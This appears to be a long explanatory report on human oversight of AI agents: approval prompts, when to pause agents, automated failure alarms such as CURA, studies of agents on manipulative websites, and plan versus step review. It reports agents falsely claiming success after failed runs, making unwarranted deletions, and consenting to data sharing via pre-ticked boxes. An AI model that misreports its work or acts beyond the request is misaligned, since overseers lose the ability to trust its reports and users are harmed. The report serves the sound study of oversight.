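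Amazon Bedrock, a service for developers who build agents, offers both kinds of prompt. With user confirmation, the developer's application receives the name of a function and its arguments, and asks the user for a yes or no. With return of control, Bedrock passes the entire call to the application, which can show it to the user, run its own checks, change the arguments or reject it. If a `place_order` call specifies express delivery, the user can change that one argument and approve the order. But return of control covers every action in a group, and the developer has to build the editing screen. If the application only displays the call with two buttons, users have no more control than they would with user confirmation.

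AgentClick shows the user an email as a draft with controls for each paragraph, a plan as a set of cards, and a code change as separate pieces to approve one by one. When users explain an edit, AgentClick saves the reason in a memory file for later runs. In one demonstration, a user asked for a lighter style with emoji in a reply, and the agent wrote the next reply the same way without being told. Users don't have to repeat corrections, but the agent could also apply a preference meant for one colleague to messages for other people.

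AgentClick can also show the user the compaction summary and let them edit it before the agent saves it. If compaction did drop Yue's instruction, she could have put it back at this step. However, *AgentClick* presents only walkthroughs of its features, with no controlled study of whether people catch more errors. The agent also submits its work for review only because written instructions tell it to, so this checkpoint has the same weakness as Yue's rule.

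Editing a plan in Magentic-UI only gives the model new text to follow, whereas if a user changes the delivery argument in a Bedrock call, the application can execute exactly what they typed. Four testers said that Magentic-UI followed their plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it had not taken their changes into account. One of the three said it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". A user who edits a plan therefore still needs a check on the actions that follow, while an edited call needs one only if the user might have made a mistake.

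Few people would want to edit the coordinates of a click, so a better third option is to let the user reply in words. Awadallah and colleagues gave their browser models a function for asking the user a question at a critical point. The user can then authorise the action, add missing information or change the proposal. In the charger example, the user could reply "yes, but with standard delivery". The model still has to carry out that reply correctly, so it would be wise to show the corrected order for approval before the final click.

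### What the reviewer sees, and what happens without one

| System | What triggers the pause | What the person sees | Possible replies | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | A fixed label, or a judge model for "maybe" actions | The proposed action beside the live browser | Accept or deny | The session shows a red dot and waits |
| Copilot Studio | A model's behaviour | A request by email or in an activity panel | Yes, no or typed information | The run stays paused, then stops at a deadline |
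| Bedrock, user confirmation | A setting for a function | The function's name and arguments | Yes or no | The developer's application decides |
| Bedrock, return of control | A setting for a group of functions | Whatever the application displays | Run, change or reject | The developer's application decides |
| AgentClick | The agent, following written instructions | An editable draft, plan or code change | Approve, edit, delete or request a rewrite | The agent waits |

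A prompt that shows only the proposed action may not give the person enough information to judge it. AWS recommends including the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences, with the key points highlighted so that reviewers don't have to read raw logs. Magentic-UI has an advantage because the user can look at the cart in the browser before accepting the order. A Copilot Studio reviewer working from an email has to follow a link to see what the agent has done. That reviewer may not be the person who asked for the work, since review requests go by default to whoever set up the tool.

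An agent should not treat an unanswered request as permission. In Copilot Studio, an unanswered request eventually stops the run. AWS advises developers to set a time limit, pass the request to a second reviewer if necessary, and normally block the operation if nobody responds. Blocking is the safe choice for a payment or a deletion, but it may let a booking expire or leave a task half done. Magentic-UI's testers wanted to leave it running while they did other things, and some of them found the red dot confusing, so an agent could wait a long time without the user realising.

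A late answer can also be a problem, because the price or stock may have changed between the agent proposing the click and the user accepting the order two hours later. An approval should therefore apply to a particular charger at a particular price, and the harness should recheck both before letting the agent click.

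## Computing when the agent should pause

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of completing ten steps without a mistake. That chance is 11% at 80% accuracy per step and 90% at 99%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps an agent can take before its chance of making no mistakes falls to about half. The limit is 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows much longer tasks.

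The calculation makes three assumptions that are not quite true: every step has the same chance of success, steps don't affect one another, and the agent never repairs a mistake. When Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running total over many turns, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and it fell further when they planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. Agents also notice and fix some of their own errors. The 35% is therefore a rough estimate, but it shows why a long run can fail even when every step looks safe.

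A person who checks an agent's work along the way can stop an early error from spoiling later steps, but each check takes time. Magentic-UI's developers used informal testing to decide when their agent should ask the user. Zhou and colleagues instead treat this as a scheduling problem and calculate which pauses should get the user to a correct result soonest.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

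Zhou and colleagues based their calculation on how eight interviewees each supervised an agent on five tasks, such as booking a hotel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, and cooking soup in the video game Overcooked. When an agent finished, participants usually compared the final screen with what they had asked for (confirming). If it looked wrong, they went through the record from the beginning until they found the first bad step (diagnosing). One common kind of error was a mismatch between the agent's log and the screenshot, such as a logged click on July 4th when the screenshot showed July 9th. Participants then told the agent how to fix the mistake (correcting) and waited while it repeated everything from that step onwards (redoing).

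Participants confirmed the result in all 40 trials, went on to diagnosis in 35 and made a correction in 33. A few departed from this sequence. In two of the invoice trials, for example, they downloaded the spreadsheet and fixed it themselves because the errors were minor and unlikely to affect later steps.

The scheduling model simplifies this behaviour by treating the work after each step as either correct or incorrect. Once the work is incorrect, it stays that way until someone intervenes. A user who confirms the work at one pause never has to look at the earlier steps again. If they find an error at the next pause, they start diagnosing it from the last confirmed step.

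### The recursion

Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the agent will next pause after step *j*. The expected time needed to reach a correct result from there is

$$T[i,j] = c_j + P_{i,j}\,V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} F_{i,m}\left(\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} d_k + f_m + \sum_{k=m}^{j} r_k + V_{m-1}\right)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $c_j$ | Time the user needs to confirm the work at step *j* |
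| $p_m$ | Chance that step *m* succeeds if everything before it is correct |
| $P_{i,j}$ | Chance that every step after *i*, up to and including *j*, succeeds: the product of their *p* values |
| $F_{i,m}$ | Chance that the first error after *i* is at step *m*: the product of the *p* values before *m*, times $1-p_m$ |
| $d_k$ | Time to inspect step *k* during diagnosis |
| $f_m$ | Time to tell the agent how to fix step *m* |
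| $r_k$ | Time the agent needs to redo step *k* |
| $V_j$ | Expected time from step *j* onwards if all later pauses are in the best places; zero once the user has confirmed the last step |

Confirmation takes the user's time whether or not the work is correct. If the work is correct, the formula adds only the time from step *j* onwards. If it isn't, the formula sums over every step where the first error could be. For an error at step *m*, the user inspects the steps from the last confirmed one up to *m* and explains the fix, and the agent redoes the steps from *m* to *j*. The last confirmed step is then the one before *m*, because the repeated work might be wrong again. The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step because it takes the same time under any schedule.

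A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules, because the agent can either pause or continue after each of the first 15 steps. Dynamic programming avoids comparing them all. It starts at the end of the task, where a check is compulsory, and works backwards. At each step it computes *T* for every possible next pause and keeps the smallest value, which it then reuses for all earlier steps. For 16 steps, this requires computing only 136 values of *T*.

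### A task with two steps

In this example, a task has two steps that each succeed 70% of the time. Confirming the work, inspecting a step, and redoing a step are each assumed to take 1 unit of time. The example leaves out correction time because the user has to explain every fix no matter when the agent pauses.

If the user has already confirmed step one, only the final check remains. There is a 30% chance that step two is wrong, which adds an inspection, a redo and a return to the same position:

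V₁ = 1 + 0.3 × (1 + 1 + V₁), so V₁ = 1.6 ÷ 0.7 = 2.29

From the start, the agent could run both steps and pause only at the end. There is a 30% chance that step one is wrong, which means one inspection and two redone steps, and a 21% chance that only step two is wrong, which means two inspections and one redone step:

Final check only = 1 + 0.3 × (1 + 2 + V₀) + 0.21 × (2 + 1 + 2.29)

V₀ is the best expected time from the start. If the final check is the better choice, V₀ is the same number as the left-hand side, and solving the equation gives 4.30. Pausing after step one costs slightly more:

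Pause after step one = 1 + 0.7 × 2.29 + 0.3 × (1 + 1 + 4.30) = 4.49

If redoing a step costs 5 instead, the order reverses.

| Cost of redoing a step | Final check only | Pause after step one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **4.30** | 4.49 |
| 5 | 9.01 | **8.00** |

Pausing after step one wastes one confirmation when both steps succeed, which happens 49% of the time. When step one fails, which happens 30% of the time, the pause saves the agent from redoing step two. When only step two fails, the pause makes no difference, because the extra confirmation replaces an inspection. The pause is therefore worthwhile if 0.3 times the time needed to redo a step is more than 0.49 times the time needed to check one, so redoing a step must take at least about 1.6 times as long as checking it.

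The schedule changes on longer tasks for the same reasons. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the agent paused less often when confirming took longer or redoing work took less time. When four steps in the middle of a 16-step task were less reliable than the others, the pauses clustered around those steps.

### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules on 48 people from a university community. They simulated the agent so that its speed and mistakes were the same for everyone, and compared the calculated pauses with a single check at the end. The mistakes came from real agents. In the shopping task, for instance, the agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item.

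| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time to redo a step | Time saved by pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 seconds | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 seconds | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 seconds | 15.6% |

The pauses reduced the average time per task by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Participants spent more time confirming in total, although each confirmation was 38% shorter because it covered fewer steps. This extra time was less than the time they saved on diagnosis and redoing steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the pauses and seven preferred the final check.

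The time saved by pausing depended heavily on where the error was. Pauses cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they added 4.5%, because the user had already stopped to confirm work that was fine.

Errors in real runs probably start early more often than they did in this experiment, which spread them fairly evenly. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the errors in 88 failed runs and found that the median error began 18% of the way through. A language model did the tracing, and its answer was within one step of a human label in 59% of the runs. Early errors are also more likely by chance alone. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, 53% of the runs that go wrong do so in the first four steps.

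However, every one of the 144 pairs of trials that Zhou and colleagues compared contained a planted error. Their own success rates imply that about a third of runs would contain no error, and pausing in those runs would only add time. The experiment doesn't provide a figure for this delay, but 12 seconds, roughly what the pauses added when errors came late, is a reasonable minimum. If the delay were 12 seconds, the pauses would save time overall only when more than about a quarter of runs contained an error.

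The total also combines the agent's working time, which made up about 78% of it, with the user's. Seven trials of about four minutes would take nearly half an hour, but the sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so participants presumably didn't sit through all of the waiting. Someone who does other work while the agent runs loses little when it redoes ten steps, and may find each pause more disruptive than these participants did. In the two-step example, counting the agent's time at a fifth of its value would make the final check the better choice.

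It is also unclear how much the exact positions of the pauses matter. Zhou and colleagues tested a range of schedules with randomly placed pauses, simulating 5,000 runs of each. As expected, too few pauses led to a lot of redone work and too many led to a lot of confirming, but the calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one. When the steps are all alike, choosing roughly the right number of pauses seems to bring most of the benefit.

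Another experiment shows more clearly how early checks stop errors from spreading. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested a chain of agents that passed work to one another, with software checking the numbers. When the check ran after every handoff, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% when it ran only at the end and 60.7% with no check. But the final check in this test could only detect errors, not send the work back. In the scheduling model, a final check leads to a correction, so checking earlier helps less.

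### When a check misses the error

The scheduling model assumes that a person who looks at incorrect work always recognises it, but the interviews had already shown that people sometimes don't. In five of the 40 trials, participants failed to identify an error. Two of these were hotel bookings where it was debatable whether the agent's choice was wrong. In the other three, all in Overcooked, participants saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the first mistake because they expected the agent to correct it later.

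In the two-step example, suppose redoing a step costs 5, the final check is perfect, and the user searches from the beginning whenever it reveals an error. If the user misses an error in step one at the pause, the pause adds a confirmation and saves nothing. It also doesn't save an inspection when only step two fails, because the user still searches both steps. Pausing is then worthwhile only if the user catches more than about 56% of the errors in step one. Whether people catch that many is a question for experiments on approval prompts and finished work, and surely depends on the task.

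Searching from the beginning at least finds the missed error, but in the scheduling model a confirmed step counts as correct from then on. A user who approves bad work at step ten and finds a problem at step twenty would start searching at step eleven, after the real error.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a run in which a human checkpoint could easily have missed an error. At step 2, a programming agent tried to move into the project's folder. The command failed without an error message, and the agent began building a website in the wrong place. No sign of the mistake appeared until step 23, when another command reported that the folder was not the project's. Someone who paused the agent at step 10 would have seen sensible-looking work and probably approved it.

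Early errors may be especially hard to recognise, even though pausing at them saves the most time. *TrajAudit* (2026) tested software that looks for the decisive mistake in a failed programming run. The software found 19% to 26% of the mistakes made in the first fifth of a run, but 54% to 57% of those around the middle. When it chose the wrong step, it usually chose one that was too late, by 14.5 steps on average. Early mistakes are harder to find because they leave little correct work to compare with the rest. This would apply to a person too, although a person also knows what they asked for.

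An imperfect check can still help a great deal. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the effect of a checker that sometimes accepts wrong steps. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success. The checker reviews every step, catches 60% of the errors, never rejects a correct step, and has the agent retry whatever it rejects. By the formula, the chance of a fully correct run is 65%, up from 35% without the checker. Checking the same step again helps only to the extent that the checks are independent, and a second look by the same tired person is not independent.

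Missed errors could also distort the schedule of pauses. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating each step's estimated success rate as the agent works, by adding to a count of successes or failures. A starting count of nine successes and one failure gives an estimate of 90%. After thirty more steps with no recorded failure, the estimate is 97.5%, and the calculated pauses become rarer. But an error the user overlooks counts as a success, so a complacent reviewer would get fewer pauses, seemingly justified by the agent's record.

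The final check has a related problem, because the model minimises the time to a correct result on the assumption that the last confirmation guarantees one. If the user approves a spreadsheet with a wrong total, the timing ends before the result is correct and the run looks efficient. The formula has no term for the later consequences of the error.

It also has no term for actions that can't be fixed by redoing them, such as sending an email to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding money and risk to the cost of redoing. They also suggest requiring a pause before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. This matches OpenAI's advice to confirm just before such an action, whereas a schedule based on time might not pause the agent until after it has sent the email.

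### More reliable agents

The experiment assumed agents that complete about a third of their tasks, which matched the benchmarks Zhou and colleagues cite. Newer agents do much better. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. It fully solved 290 (80%), averaging 19 actions per task. By the multiplication at the start of this section, that corresponds to a success rate of about 99% per action.

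The agent's success rate makes a large difference to the schedule. For a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues calculated the best pauses at success rates from 60% to 99%. Up to about 70%, the agent should pause after nearly every step. Above 80% the number of pauses drops quickly, and at 99% only the final check remains. In the two-step example with a redo cost of 5, the pause is no longer worthwhile once each step's success rate exceeds about 85%. Under this model, the user of a good current agent should therefore wait until the end of a short task to check it.

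Longer tasks are different because more work is at risk the further the agent gets from its last check. Computer scientists faced this problem before language models existed, in long computations that could go wrong without any visible sign. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) is about how best to space checks and saved copies. Its method always verifies the data just before the last copy in each cycle, so that there is a sound version to return to.

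Zhao and colleagues apply a similar rule to agents. Software checks the agent's work at regular intervals and, if it finds an error, discards everything since the last successful check. The best interval grows roughly with the square root of the effort per check divided by the error rate. If a check takes as much effort as four steps, the agent should run for about 18 steps between checks at a 1% error rate, and about 38 at 0.25%. Cutting the error rate to a quarter therefore only roughly doubles the interval.

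In tests on 16-step arithmetic problems with the GPT-6 Astra model, the rule correctly predicted the lowest-cost interval between checks at three costs per check. The check was a program that never missed an error, and its cost didn't depend on how much work it covered. A person, however, takes longer to review forty steps than four. Zhao and colleagues show that if the cost of a check is proportional to the number of steps, checking after every step is best. Human review falls between these two cases, because each interruption takes a fixed amount of time and each extra step adds some reading.

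### An alarm during the run

The alternative to a schedule is to let the agent run and alert someone when its behaviour looks suspicious. Kumar and colleagues built CURA to do this. It can't rely on the agent to report trouble, because 64 of the 71 failed runs in their test ended with a claim of success. In one of them, the agent had written "Wait, I've been going in circles" in its reasoning before it declared the task done.

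After each action, CURA combines six measurements into a score, including how much text the agent produces, how often it writes phrases such as "not working" or "try again", whether the screen changes as it would in a successful run, and whether the agent keeps returning to screens it has already seen. CURA adds the score to a running total, subtracts a small fixed amount, and never lets the total fall below zero. The subtractions soon cancel out a brief difficulty, but if the trouble continues, the total rises until it crosses a threshold and sets off the alarm. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs, so that at most 10% of such runs should trigger the alarm.

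At this setting, the alarm went off in 42.3% of the failed runs and 6.6% of the successful ones. In the failures it detected, the median warning came 31 steps before the end of the run. A more sensitive setting detected 60.6% of failures but raised false alarms in 15.9% of successful runs and reduced the median lead time to 19 steps. These lead times are measured from the end of the run, so they don't show whether the alarm came before the agent did any damage.

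Kumar and colleagues also tested a much simpler alarm, which goes off whenever a run reaches a certain length, and it did almost as well. Set at step 40, it detected 34% of failures. It raised false alarms in only 6.9% of successful runs, because most of them had finished by then. With its extra measurements, CURA caught about six more of the 71 failures. For a user without such a system, a single pause at an unusually late step would be a simple substitute.

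CURA used another language model, Claude Opus 5, as the overseer instead of a person. When the more sensitive alarm went off, the overseer read the task, the plan, the recent steps and the current screen, then either sent the agent a short correction or made it plan again. In reruns of 70 failed tasks, the alarm went off in 38, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. Some would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and Kumar and colleagues consider 13 changed results consistent with ordinary variation between runs.

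The user might do better than the overseer because they know what they wanted, or worse because they haven't been following the run. The alarm wouldn't indicate what to look for. Kumar and colleagues tried to predict from the same measurements whether a new plan would fix a failure, and their results were close to chance. The user would still have to diagnose the error, perhaps by looking through dozens of steps.

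CURA also misses failures that look like success. It detected 61% of failures in tasks that involved several applications, where agents tend to struggle for a long time, but only two of nine in the browser and none of the five in document editing and the media player. Most of the missed runs were short and uneventful and ended with a confident but wrong claim. In one document task, the agent smoothly carried out a plan that was based on wrong assumptions about formatting and included unwarranted deletions. A user who read the plan closely during a plan review could have caught these errors.

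False alarms will also make up a larger share of alarms as agents improve. At the stricter setting in this test, 30 alarms occurred in failed runs and 19 in successful ones, so about two in five were false. If only 5% of runs failed and the detection rates stayed the same, about three in four would be false. People supervising reliable agents would then begin to habituate and ignore the alarms.

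## Four ways of supervising an agent on live websites

An alarm or a scheduled pause gets someone to look at the agent's work, but they still have to notice what is wrong with it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, studied this with 48 people who supervised an agent on live websites under four strategies. One strategy paused the agent only at risky actions, and another asked the person to confirm every action. In the third, the person and the agent shared the work, based on a plan the person had reviewed. The fourth combined the plan and the individual steps in a richer interface.

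Earlier research had mostly tested such features one at a time, which made it hard to compare whole strategies. Chen and colleagues describe each strategy by its delegation structure (how the person and the agent divide the work) and its engagement level (how involved the person is during the work).

### Exposure and correction

Suppose an agent is buying a lamp, and the shop's form asks for a date of birth it doesn't need. A user who reviews the plan might add "check out as a guest and leave optional fields blank", so that the agent never starts typing the date. Without that line, the agent may start filling in the field, and the user has to notice and stop it. Editing the plan reduces exposure, which is how often a problematic action arises. Stopping the agent counts toward correction, which is how often the user successfully intervenes once such an action is visible.

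Chen and colleagues found that the choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than how well they corrected them. Such actions arose less often under the plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at dealing with those that remained.

It makes sense that a plan would mainly affect exposure, because it sets the route before the agent opens a page. A user who can edit the plan, as in Magentic-UI, can rule out whole kinds of behaviour in one line. When the agent asks for approval of a single click, it has already chosen the site and the form. The user can still refuse the click, but only if they notice something wrong with it.

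The correction results are harder to interpret because researchers can measure correction only in runs where a problem appeared. If a plan prevents the obvious problems, the remaining ones will be harder to spot. In the invented example below, people always correct 80% of obvious problems and 20% of subtle ones.

| | Problems in 100 runs | Corrected | Correction rate | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
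| Without a plan | 40 obvious, 40 subtle | 40 | 50% | 40 |
| With a plan | 10 obvious, 40 subtle | 16 | 32% | 34 |

The correction rate falls from 50% to 32%, even though people are just as good at spotting each kind of problem and fewer runs end badly. If the plan had prevented the subtle problems instead, supervision would have seemed to improve. The last column is therefore the most useful for choosing between strategies, because it combines exposure and correction.

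A strategy that prevents many problems leaves fewer cases in which to measure how well people correct them. With 48 participants, a modest improvement could easily have gone undetected. The result is better read as a lack of evidence that plans help people intervene than as evidence that they don't.

Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every subjective measure either. The strategies differed most clearly in participants' trust, and those differences depended on the context.

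### A risky step that looks routine

The qualitative findings of Chen and colleagues suggest that whether people intervened depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether they could tell, during the run, that a risky moment called for their judgement.

Unlike habituation, this problem can affect a user who reads every word of a prompt. They may still approve a request to accept a shop's terms, because people routinely accept terms on websites. The step is visible, but it looks like the harmless ones before it. Asking for more confirmations would not help this user, and might make the risky step look even more ordinary. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that maximising human involvement is not enough, and that supervision has to draw the person's attention to important moments early enough for them to act.

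Some websites deliberately make those moments hard to recognise. Dark patterns are designs that push or trick people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box or an extra item in the cart. They are a good test of supervision because nothing on the page breaks and the agent can finish the task as if nothing were wrong.

### Agents on manipulative websites

For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 websites modelled on well-known shops, social networks and video services, and put one dark pattern in each. They first tested six agents without supervision. Four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) operating a browser through a program called Browser Use. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator, were designed to operate graphical interfaces.

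Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each fell for six of the 16 designs. All four general-purpose models did not untick a pre-ticked box that consented to sharing the user's information for advertising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 had mentioned the box in their reasoning, and one of them wrote that no interaction was needed because the box was already ticked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also detected a duplicate item in the cart but went on to the checkout.

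Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the designs and stopping to ask the user about the other five. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

Most of the successful runs showed little sign of caution. No agent explicitly recognised a dark pattern in more than six of the 16 tasks. On the shopping sites, avoiding the dark pattern often meant only buying a different product from the one with the countdown timer or the emotional slogan. Agents tended to pick the first or cheapest item, and an agent that shops this way will avoid a product with a misleading label when it is expensive but buy it when it is cheap.

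A later benchmark, *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), supports this reading. It tested agents on 600 generated tasks with dark patterns and 100 archived from real websites. Misleading popularity claims worked on GPT-4o in 90% of attempts, although the same model had avoided the one such claim in the study by Tang and colleagues. Across all the generated tasks, the dark patterns worked on GPT-5 in 70.8% of attempts and on people in 31.0%. Without the dark patterns, GPT-5 completed every task, so the websites themselves were not too difficult for it.

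An agent's trial runs helped shape the generated tricks, which may have made them unusually effective against agents. But GPT-5 did no better on the real websites, where it fell for 69.9% of the tricks. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were also more susceptible, and neither warnings in the agent's instructions nor separate guardrail models protected agents consistently. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. Still, general improvements in capability had not solved the problem by then, which leaves a lot for the supervisor to catch.

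### People watching Operator

Tang and colleagues then recruited 22 people, who each did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight. The researchers did not reveal that the study was about manipulative design. They showed participants recordings of Operator at work, to avoid long waits and give everyone the same runs. Participants could pause the video. Letting it play counted as approving the agent's actions, and skipping the rest counted as disagreeing.

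In the paper's table of results, supervision made people more likely to avoid the trick in ten of the 16 tasks and less likely in two. Avoidance stayed at 100% in the other four. The paper reports an improvement in 14 tasks, which the table doesn't quite support. The average avoidance rate across tasks rose from 72% when people worked alone to 85% when they supervised. The table below gives the tasks where the agent stopped to ask, followed by three others.

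| What the website did | Operator unsupervised | People alone | People supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked a box that consents to advertising | Asked | 33% | 80% |
| Worded a consent box confusingly | Asked | 45% | 82% |
| Made sharing data a condition of subscribing | Asked | 25% | 50% |
| Required an account before commenting | Asked | 40% | 25% |
| Hid a data-sharing clause deep in the terms | Asked | 20% | 33% |
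| Added an extra product to the cart | Avoided | 70% | 100% |
| Made an advert look like a search result | Avoided | 70% | 92% |
| Claimed that 300 people had bought the item | Avoided | 100% | 91% |

Only about ten to twelve people did each task in each condition, so small differences mean little. The drop on the popularity claim comes from a single person. According to the interview coding, one participant disagreed with the agent's choice and then relied on popularity instead, and this may well be the same person. If so, that participant overrode a good decision by the agent.

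The comparison is also with people using the websites without an agent, rather than with Operator working alone. On the 11 tasks where Operator had avoided the trick unaided, a supervisor could usually succeed by letting the video play. On those tasks, supervised runs avoided the trick 98% of the time on average, compared with 90% for people alone. That improvement may be due more to the agent than to the supervisor.

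On the other five tasks, Operator had recognised in its unsupervised runs that it should consult the user. People did worst on these tasks, avoiding the trick 33% of the time alone and 54% when supervising. An agent can therefore pause at the right point and still hand the decision to someone who will get it wrong nearly half the time.

The scoring makes these failures look somewhat worse than they were. In the last three of those five tasks, the only way to succeed was to abandon the task. Someone who understood that commenting required an account and was happy to create one counted as manipulated. One participant correctly said that some websites "require you to create login credentials in order to post". Participants had nothing to lose by skipping, since the accounts and purchases were fictional. Many hadn't identified the trick but skipped when the agent did something unexpected, such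 as failing to scroll through the terms. In real use, this caution would leave users without the subscription they had asked for.

Participants also had no way to correct the agent and let it continue, for instance by unticking the ticked box when they spotted it. With that option, supervision might have worked better and prevented fewer tasks from being completed.

### Narrowed and divided attention

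People supervising an agent sometimes avoided a deceptive design without noticing it. After each task, participants reported whether they had seen any deceptive design. They said no 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. The difference is small, but the interviews support it. Among the reasons for success when people worked alone, Tang and colleagues coded 22 instances of recognising that the website was designed to deceive. Their list for supervised successes has no such category, but it includes 17 instances in which the participant had not noticed the dark pattern because of the pace or the limited view of the page.

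One reason is that people watched what the agent was doing and ignored the rest of the page. Four participants admitted looking only at the item Operator had selected. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones". Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, but later returned to the website and realised the bags might be too small.

This narrow focus is sometimes harmless. A shopper who never sees a false "only two left" label on another product can't be rushed into buying it. The focus matters when a better option is somewhere the agent didn't look, or when a trick is on the agent's path but outside the element it clicks, as with the ticked box beside the Subscribe button.

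The interface also divided people's attention. One panel showed the agent's plan in text and another showed its actions. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for instance by assuming that it had picked the cheapest product. This guessing left them less time to study the website. Participants paid more attention when the agent asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, and almost always examined the action before agreeing to it.

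The study did not test plan review, so it can't show whether reviewing a plan would have worked better than watching the agent. It does show a weakness of step review that more diligence would not fix. Step review usually directs the person to the agent's next action, but a dark pattern can depend on something the agent leaves untouched.

### Editing the plan or checking the steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the two kinds of review separately and together. It divided 248 people into four groups. One group let the agent plan and act automatically, one checked each step, one edited the plan, and one did both. Those checking steps could approve an action, give feedback on it or specify a different one. The six simulated tasks included exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model.

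Overall, neither kind of review reliably improved the results. The individual tasks are more informative, because the errors were in different places.

| Share of correct outcomes | Automatic | Steps checked | Plan edited | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
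| Trip (correct plan, wrong choice later) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions. The plan put both into one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so it left one out. Checking the steps never fixed the error, perhaps because each action looked fine and the fault was a missing action. Users could fix it by editing the plan, but few managed to. Among those who could read the plan but not edit it, between 80% and 89% said they trusted it to produce the right outcome.

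For the trip, by contrast, the plan was correct, but during the run the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, which editing the plan could not prevent. Checking the steps helped, though more than three-quarters of the people who did so still ended up with a wrong result. They could compare the agent's choice with the request and change it but, like the participants in the study by Chen and colleagues, they often didn't recognise when to step in.

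Reviewers can also do damage. In the alarm task, the original plan was perfect, and editing it reduced the share of correct outcomes. People's edits lowered the average quality in all three tasks with perfect plans. Some of this is probably due to the strict format, in which a badly divided step could lose an action. The participants had learned the rules in a short tutorial, and current agents don't usually need such a rigid plan. But better models also write better plans, so there are more good plans that editing could make worse.

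The study by He and colleagues probably overstates how badly people judged the plans. They counted trust as mistaken whenever a plan was less than perfect, even if it worked. The agent completed a credit card payment correctly in 78% of fully automatic runs despite a flawed plan, so people who trusted that plan were usually right about the outcome. The incentives were also weak, since participants earned a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result, and the transactions involved no real money. Someone exchanging 10,000 euros of their own would presumably read more carefully.

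These results are compatible with the lower exposure that Chen and colleagues found with plan-based strategies. A user reviewing a plan can rule out problems they know to expect, such as optional purchases or sharing unnecessary personal data. They are much less likely to notice a flaw in how the software will carry out a step that looks sensible. Plan review is therefore more useful for setting limits than for testing whether the plan will work.

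Step review has to catch whatever gets past those limits. To make that easier, Tang and colleagues recommend marking on the page what the agent inspected and which warning signs it found. But an agent can't flag a dark pattern it doesn't recognise, and theirs rarely recognised them. Some checks don't require recognising manipulation. Software could compare the cart with the request and point out any extra item, or list every consent box that will be ticked when the agent submits the form. With a prompt reading "This also agrees to share your data with advertisers, which you did not ask for", the user would know what there is to decide.

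## Approving each command in Claude Code

Most approval prompts show only the command, and the same command can be harmless in one project and disastrous in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard pair of commands whose effect depends on a file in the project. Someone who sees only the command can't tell whether it will delete a folder that the rebuild will recreate or the source code and its history.

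Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve or reject commands like this one by default. Anthropic then gave most of these decisions to a classifier and published figures on how people had been answering the prompts, along with the results of a trial in which 1,053 paid testers each faced one dangerous command.

### A prompt before each change

Claude Code could originally read files in the project without asking, but it asked permission before editing a file, running most shell commands or reaching the network. It still works this way in manual mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes two ways to avoid the prompts. The user could run the agent in a sandbox, which was safe but needed configuring for each new capability, or start it with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which removed the prompts without replacing them.

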